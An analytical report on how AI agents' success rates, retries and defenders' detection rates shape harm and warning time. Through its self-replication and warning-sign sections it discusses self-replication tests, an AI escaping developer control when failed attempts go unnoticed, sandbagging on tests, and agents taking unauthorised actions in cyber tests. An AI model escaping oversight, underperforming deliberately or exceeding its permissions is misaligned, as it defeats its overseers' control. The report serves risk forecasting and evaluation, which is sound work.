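### How many tries one success takes

To find how many independent tries give a 90% chance of at least one success, we set 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ equal to 0.9 and solve for k:

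k = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − s), or about 2.3/s when s is small

At a 5% success rate, k is 45. At 1% it is 230, and at 0.1% about 2,300.

To have the same 90% confidence that all 45 tries would succeed, someone would need a success rate of 99.77% per try. Under the multiplication rule, an agent needs 97.0% reliability per step to complete a 100-step task 5% of the time, and 99.998% to complete it 99.77% of the time. The higher success rate therefore requires a per-step error rate more than a thousand times lower, which is about ten halvings. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the hazard rate is constant, that reduction takes about three years.

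A short test can easily miss a success rate high enough to let someone who keeps trying do harm. If an agent fails all ten runs of a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, eight tries give a 90% chance of at least one success.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that the cost of a success must include the failed attempts and the effort of reviewing them. At a 5% success rate, an agent needs 20 attempts per success on average, so each success costs 20 times as much as a single attempt, plus the cost of reviewing the attempts.

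Recognising a successful attempt may be harder than producing one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 maths problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the model's most common answer was right for only 45%. A user with no answer key could not have identified many of the correct answers. Success is easy to check for some harmful goals, such as a break-in, because the attacker can see whether they have gained access. For others, such as producing a long technical plan, people may not learn whether the plan works until they carry it out.

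### Why the gain from more tries levels off

The 45-try figure also assumes that the agent has a 5% chance of succeeding at the particular task on each try. Usually we know only its average success rate over many tasks. Bay and Yearick show that putting an average into the pass@k formula gives the highest possible answer, and the true value is lower if the success rate varies between tasks.

Suppose an agent's average success rate is 5% per try because it has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. For a task chosen at random, 45 tries give it just under a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and more tries cannot raise that chance above 50%.

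Less extreme variation slows the gains instead of stopping them. Suppose success rates still average 5%, but about a third of tasks are below 1% and about a sixth are above 10%. If the rates follow a beta distribution, which is one plausible fit, 45 tries give a 59% chance of success, and a 90% chance takes about 900. Halving the remaining chance of failure then takes roughly four times as many tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that gains slow this way when the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero.

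In the tests of office work, Opus 5's success rate varied widely between tasks. If it had had a 66.5% chance at every task, it would have solved practically all of them at least once in 20 tries, and only 0.03% of them all 20 times. It actually solved 79% at least once and 48% every time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends treating such a gap as a warning that the tries may not be independent.

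In Bay and Yearick's data, nearly all of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. Repeated tries at the same problem were close to independent, with a correlation of about 0.0007. If an agent fails a task 45 times, it is therefore probably because it can hardly ever do the task, not because it was unlucky. Other copies of the model would then have the same weakness, a common-cause failure like those that limit voting.

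This protects a particular target much better than it protects everyone. If an attacker tries once against each of 45 unrelated targets, chosen at random from a group in which attacks succeed 5% of the time on average, the chance of at least one success is back to 90%, however much the targets vary. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers can often choose their targets, so they may do even better by picking the weakest.

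### When defenders notice failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says the usual estimates of pass@k are valid only if earlier attempts leave conditions unchanged for later ones. Benchmarks meet this requirement by resetting the environment after every attempt, but a failed attack in the real world may set off an alarm.

Suppose that on each try the agent succeeds with probability s, and defenders catch it and stop it for good with probability q. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and tries again. Its chance of ever succeeding is:

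s + (1 − s − q)s + (1 − s − q)²s + … = s/(s + q)

If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each try and keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, it eventually succeeds 91% of the time when defenders catch it on 0.5% of tries, 50% of the time when they catch it on 5%, and 10% of the time when they catch it on 45%. Only the ratio of the success rate to the detection rate matters, so doubling the detection rate lowers the chance of eventual success as much as halving the agent's success rate per try.

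Safety tests of attack skills often measure the chance that a try succeeds (s) but leave the chance that a failed try is caught (q) at zero. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which had no defenders, Kimi K3 finished one run in ten. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 tries would give it a 90% chance of taking over the network at least once. If defenders caught a tenth of its failures, and being caught ended the attack, its chance of ever succeeding would be 53%. If they caught half, it would be 18%.

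The formula also assumes that s and q stay the same, which probably favours the attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that failed attacks can reveal an attacker's methods and equipment, and that more attempts raise the chance of discovery. Defenders then share what they learn. If an agent began with a 5% chance of success per attempt, and each failure led defenders to make fixes that cut that chance by a fifth, its chance of ever succeeding would be only about 22%, even if nobody ever caught it.

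### Silent failure and single chances

The required success rate, s, depends heavily on the proportion of failures that defenders catch, c. The chance that an attempt fails and is caught is q = c(1 − s), and a 90% chance of eventual success requires s = 9c/(1 + 9c).

| Share of failures that defenders catch | Success rate needed per try | Average number of tries before success or capture |
|---|---|---|
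| 0.1% | 0.9% | 101 |
| 1% | 8% | 11 |
| 10% | 47% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 90% | 1 |

In the top row, a failure has little consequence and is rarely noticed, so an agent that fails more than 99% of the time is still reliable enough to do harm. In the bottom row, the first failure ends the attempt, and the agent must be right nine times in ten. If nobody ever noticed a failure and tries were unlimited, any success rate above zero would be enough.

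For a 100-step task, moving from the top row to the bottom means raising per-step reliability from 95.4% to 99.9%, which cuts the error rate about 44-fold. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, this takes 20 months (five and a half doublings) with a constant hazard rate, or 41 months (about eleven and a half doublings) with METR's average slope. These figures are rough, because nobody has good data on tasks that agents complete less than 1% of the time. But they suggest that agents could become able to carry out a harm that tolerates failed attempts years before they can carry out an equally long one that doesn't.

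Many projects combine steps that an agent can retry with steps that it must get right the first time, and the second kind largely determines how reliable the agent needs to be. Suppose an agent has 97% reliability per step on a 100-step project. If it has only one chance at the whole project, it succeeds about 5% of the time. If it can repeat the first 80 steps in private until they work, 26 tries give it a 90% chance of completing them. It then has a 54% chance of getting through the last 20 steps at the first attempt, so overall it succeeds about half the time.

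### Whether this favours attackers

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that unreliable AI helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers need only one success while defenders must stop every attack without disrupting normal work. A defensive system that often raises false alarms or breaks the software it protects may be worse than none.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* illustrates the attacker's advantage with a strong defensive agent that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weaker attacking agent that finds only a thousand. The attack can work if the defender missed one of those thousand. If the defender had a 99.9% chance of fixing each one, independently of the others, at least one would remain open 63% of the time. But if the defender finds everything the attacker does, none remains open, so correlation between what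 the two agents find helps the defender.

There is also some evidence against a general advantage for attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents simultaneously attacked and defended the same machines. When defenders counted as successful only if they also kept their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. The contests left out the slow software updates of real organisations, which the paper acknowledges handicap defenders. Defenders can also use unreliable agents for work that tolerates failure. A company looking for flaws in its own software can discard 44 useless reports and act on the 45th, provided it can tell which one is right.

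### The harms that come first

A dangerous task becomes feasible well before agents are reliable if attempts are cheap, failures go unnoticed, and the person running the agent can recognise a success. If any of many targets will do, it becomes feasible even earlier. Searching a private copy of a program for security flaws fits these conditions, because no defender sees the failed attempts. Fraud aimed at large numbers of people fits them fairly well, although victims and banks report some failed attempts.

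Work that needs physical experiments falls in between. Failures may stay private, but each one uses up materials and perhaps weeks, so 230 tries may not be feasible.

Staying hidden inside a closely watched network requires much higher reliability. If an agent has to take 1,000 actions, and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, it stays hidden only 37% of the time. A physical attack that can be attempted only once also requires high reliability. The same may be true of an AI system trying to escape its developer's control, since the developer could respond to one visible failure by shutting down every copy. But if developers miss most failed attempts or don't act on them, such a system needs far less reliability.

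## Whether threshold effects leave warning time

How much warning people get before a dangerous ability causes serious harm depends partly on how fast agents improve and partly on what testers measure, how often they test and which models they can access.

### Why a dangerous ability could seem to appear suddenly

A test that counts only completed tasks can show no progress while an agent improves a great deal. Suppose testers run each new model 20 times on a 100-step task, and each model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

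| Per-step error rate | True success rate | Likely successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 2% | 13% | 2 or 3 |
| 1% | 37% | 7 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 12 |

The first two models would probably get the same score, although the second succeeds 70 times as often. Someone who could keep trying would need about 135 attempts with the second model for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 9,600 with the first.

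New models are also released months apart, so each brings several months of progress at once. In about three months, the best models went from completing none of their attempts at AISI's 32-step simulated attack to completing more than half.

The public sees this progress late because developers don't release their newest models right away. According to Rodriguez, METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three internal models that were better than anything the company had released. Infobae reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. TheZvi points out that with only the public models, a reader could have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

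A developer can also run its models far more than outsiders can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom TheZvi quotes, estimates that the difference in computing power is something like 10,000-fold. The estimate is loose, but even a much smaller difference would matter for any task where one success in many tries is enough.

Independent testers may take longer still. METR warns that it may not measure a model's time horizon until some time after release, and that it skips some models. Its measurements can also be imprecise. For example, its range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which spans about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

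Low scores may also reflect weak testing. The UK's AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute has also confirmed that models can underperform on tests when told to. It had not caught a model doing this unprompted, but its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

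### Which signs come early enough

Testers can detect improvement before agents regularly complete a long task. They can track the per-step error rate in failed runs, give agents shorter versions of the task, or look for very rare successes.

The next table compares these signs for a task of fixed length, assuming horizons double every 3.6 months. In each range, one end assumes a constant hazard rate and the other uses METR's average slope.

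| Sign | How long before 90% success | How long before 1% success |
|---|---|---|
| One success in 100,000 tries | 24–82 months | 5–41 months |
| 90% success on a task a hundredth as long | 24 months | between 4 months before and 17 months after |
| 10% success on the task itself | 16–26 months | 4–14 months after |
| 90% success on a task a tenth as long | 12 months | 8–29 months after |

Every warning sign appears at least a year before the task is routine. But a 1% success rate may be enough to cause harm when failed attempts don't prevent a later success, and agents reach that rate before most of the signs appear. Someone who waited for agents to become reliable at a tenth of the task would be at least eight months too late for such a harm. The longest times in the table also depend on METR's curve holding at success rates nobody has measured.

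Results on cyber tasks support both sides. The AI Security Institute grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. On apprentice-level tasks, success rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% about two years later, which gave plenty of notice that models were getting better at hacking. But the best models then went from completing none of the expert-level challenges to 73% of them in about a year. The institute noted in May 2026 that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so a forecast based on those trends would have been late.

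### Measuring success rates of one in 100,000

Most tests give a model only a few tries at each problem. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called PassUntil, which lets a model keep answering until it gets a problem right once or twice, or has tried about 100,000 times. If the model needs K tries to get r right answers, its estimated success rate is r/K. PassUntil can therefore detect abilities that an ordinary test would score as zero.

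An estimate from one success is very rough. If the first right answer comes on the 10,000th try, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 400,000 to one in 2,700. Averaging over many problems makes the estimate more precise.

Hu's team trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the results of models up to 1.5 billion to predict how the largest would do, with this formula:

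success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants the researchers estimate from the smaller models. For one series of models, they predicted a 5.987% success rate at writing short programs, and the true rate was 5.990%. The paper's headline error of 0.05% comes from this prediction, which was their best result. On a test of guessing film titles from emojis, they predicted 0.31% with the same method and the true rate was 0.26%, an error of 19%.

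Even a 19% error would hardly matter for a warning, since no sensible decision depends on the difference between 0.26% and 0.31%. A bigger limitation is that the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one. Krajewski and colleagues predicted further ahead with a similar formula, but only from models that already scored clearly above chance, so their result is not evidence that tiny success rates predict large ones.

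Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow their formula. On five of eight tasks that asked models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success rose faster than the formula allows. They could fit a more complicated curve afterwards, but they had not predicted the rise. On the other three tasks, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries.

Hu's team considered whether success on these tasks grew faster than the formula predicts because the tasks involve several steps, and proved that this would have the opposite effect. If each step follows the formula, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. A forecaster who extrapolated from small models would then warn too early. The team suggests instead that a model may contain more than one way of solving a problem, and that a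 better way takes over as the model grows. In that case, small models succeed by the inferior method, and the forecast is too low. The team describes its evidence for this explanation as superficial.

The method takes a lot of compute on long agent tasks. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each run of its 32-step attack, so 100,000 runs could use ten trillion. Testers can avoid most of this by testing stages separately. If a task has five stages and an agent completes each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 100,000 tries. Testers would need about 300,000 full runs to be 95% sure of seeing a success, but only 29 runs of any one stage. But they would have to start each stage from a correct position, and they would miss errors that build up between stages.

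*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related approach by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who used performance on simpler tasks to predict performance on harder ones. They found that abilities that appear late are harder to predict than others, but still somewhat predictable.

### From a thousand queries to a million

A developer may also want to know whether a model it already has will do something dangerous once millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from a small sample of queries. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary test. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger sample.

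The prediction relies on a pattern in which −ln Q tends to shrink by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold, where Q is the probability that the worst of n queries produces the behaviour. If the worst of 100 queries produces it 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 produces it 0.1% of the time, −ln Q has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour 0.6% of the time, and the worst of a million about 5% of the time.

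The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and theirs were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

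They also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts were reasonably accurate here too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might behave differently when it can act freely.

The method is therefore useful for finding out whether an existing model is dangerous at scale, but it can't predict what the next model will do. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble the sample, whereas people who want a harmful answer will change their approach until something works. Their largest samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

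### Warning signs for self-replication

Self-replication is a good test of whether early signs appear, because researchers began measuring the separate skills it requires before any model could complete the whole task. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. To do this, it would have to obtain money, computing power and its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), install itself on new machines and stay there.

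The AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test these separate abilities. According to AISI, a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. AISI found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take about three years at most, which is within the range of transition times for groups of tasks.

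If self-replication took four independent stages with these success rates, the success rate of a full attempt would have risen from at most 1 in 160,000 to about 13%. An end-to-end test would have shown no successes for most of that period, while scores on the component tests rose steadily. The real chance in 2025 was probably far below 13%. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. All the tests were simplified, and an agent in the real world would also have to avoid detection.

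Models later managed some of the harder stages under easy conditions. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes an experiment that Palisade Research published in 2026. Researchers told several models to break into other computers on a test network and copy themselves there, and some succeeded. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly replied that the researchers had planted weaknesses in the network, and that copying 100 gigabytes onto each new machine would attract attention at a company with even moderate monitoring.

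According to *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* (Ganglani, 2026), Anthropic warned in October that models were getting close to copying themselves onto new hardware and keeping themselves running without human help. People following the component tests would have had at least a year's notice of this. It is unclear how much notice remains before a model can do it against real defences, because none of these tests measures that.

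### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models moved up its cyber levels much faster. As a precaution, the company first treated a model as High in cyber ability on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

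Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a model as Critical if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) adds that such a model could devise the attack strategy itself when given only a broad goal.

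In seven months, the time horizon doubles about twice at METR's recent pace. Seven months is shorter than the 16 months or more that agents need to go from rare to routine success on a group of tasks, but close to the eight months estimated for a single task. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's levels are judgments about what a model can do, not success rates. People outside the company had seven months' notice if they treated the High rating as the warning, but less than four weeks if they waited for OpenAI to mention Critical.

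In mid-2026, agents undergoing security tests took unauthorised actions against real organisations and people. Earlier measurements had given some warning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study, finished before the incidents, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without people's knowledge. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also found five models breaking the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of cyber test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the incident at AISI, agents took unauthorised action on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. The earlier figures covered all kinds of rule-breaking, so they suggested how often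 agents would misbehave but not how serious the worst cases would be. Testers can now look for such behaviour more safely by using a language model to simulate every consequence. In tests of this kind, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

### Thresholds, margins and test intervals

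AI companies' safety frameworks tie precautions to levels of ability. Under its framework, OpenAI tests a model before deployment and delays the release or adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. It also acts when it can't rule out that a model has reached a level, which creates a margin for error. In August, it paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical level. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had done the same with biology in 2025.

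The size of this margin depends on judgment, because neither published description of the Critical level includes a success rate or a number of attempts. A model that breaks into a well-protected system once in 100 attempts might or might not count as Critical, although that rate could be enough for an attacker whose failures go unnoticed.

Anthropic has a numerical threshold for a different danger, the acceleration of AI research. Rodriguez explains that the company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then. In August, it reported that the speed-up was less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the threshold.

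The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A rule with a margin would take effect when the top of the confidence interval reached the threshold, and the top of METR's interval was already well above 2.

The margin a framework needs also depends on the time between tests. Suppose a company tests every six months and wants to act before agents complete a dangerous task 10% of the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about threefold between tests. The table shows how low the success rate must be at one test to stay below 10% until the next.

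| How success rises | Highest safe rate at the earlier test | Runs needed to see one success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 0.07% | about 4,500 |
| Single-task estimate (2.2 doublings from 10% to 90%) | 0.4% | about 750 |
| METR's average slope | 4% | about 75 |

The last column gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. At any of the three rates, a ten-run test would usually produce no successes. The company would therefore have to test stages separately, use a method like PassUntil, or test more often. If it wanted to stay below 1% instead of 10%, it would need an even larger margin.

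Independent assessments are becoming broader, but they take time. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which helps with the problem of unreleased models. But METR's later investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough for horizons to grow by about 60%.

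Safeguards can add some time after a model becomes dangerous. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when malicious people can readily use it. If the best models refuse harmful requests, those people must wait for an unprotected model to catch up. The buffer doesn't help against an AI system acting on its own inside the company that built it.

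### Who expects a long warning

If Naam is right that horizons on real work are short and growing slowly, people should have ample warning. The rise in success that OpenAI reported between March and October was also gradual. If dangerous projects are as messy as research, agents should visibly struggle with ordinary long projects for years before they can reliably carry out harmful ones. But Naam's figures measure reliable success, so they are little help in predicting harms that need only one success in a hundred tries.

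Those who expect little warning focus on AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez writes that after METR's report on Anthropic, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and now thought superintelligence was much more likely to arrive within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. TheZvi had not expected so many people to be surprised, since the companies had been warning of this for some time.

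These reactions are some evidence about warning time. Specialists who followed the subject closely had underestimated the acceleration, partly because the most informative data were private. But the change was visible inside Anthropic for about a year before METR's report, so the company had more warning than the public.

The two sides trust different measurements. Naam wants forecasters to rely on results from actual work, and criticises Anthropic for publishing less of this data than OpenAI. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. TheZvi quotes him as expecting Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The case for a short warning time would be weaker if that share stalled for long, or if computing power or ideas clearly ran short.

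Future figures from OpenAI could test Naam's view. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI researchers' tasks doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 minutes to about two hours in a year. If it doubles every 19 months, as one reading of the data from March to October implies, it will reach only 25 minutes.
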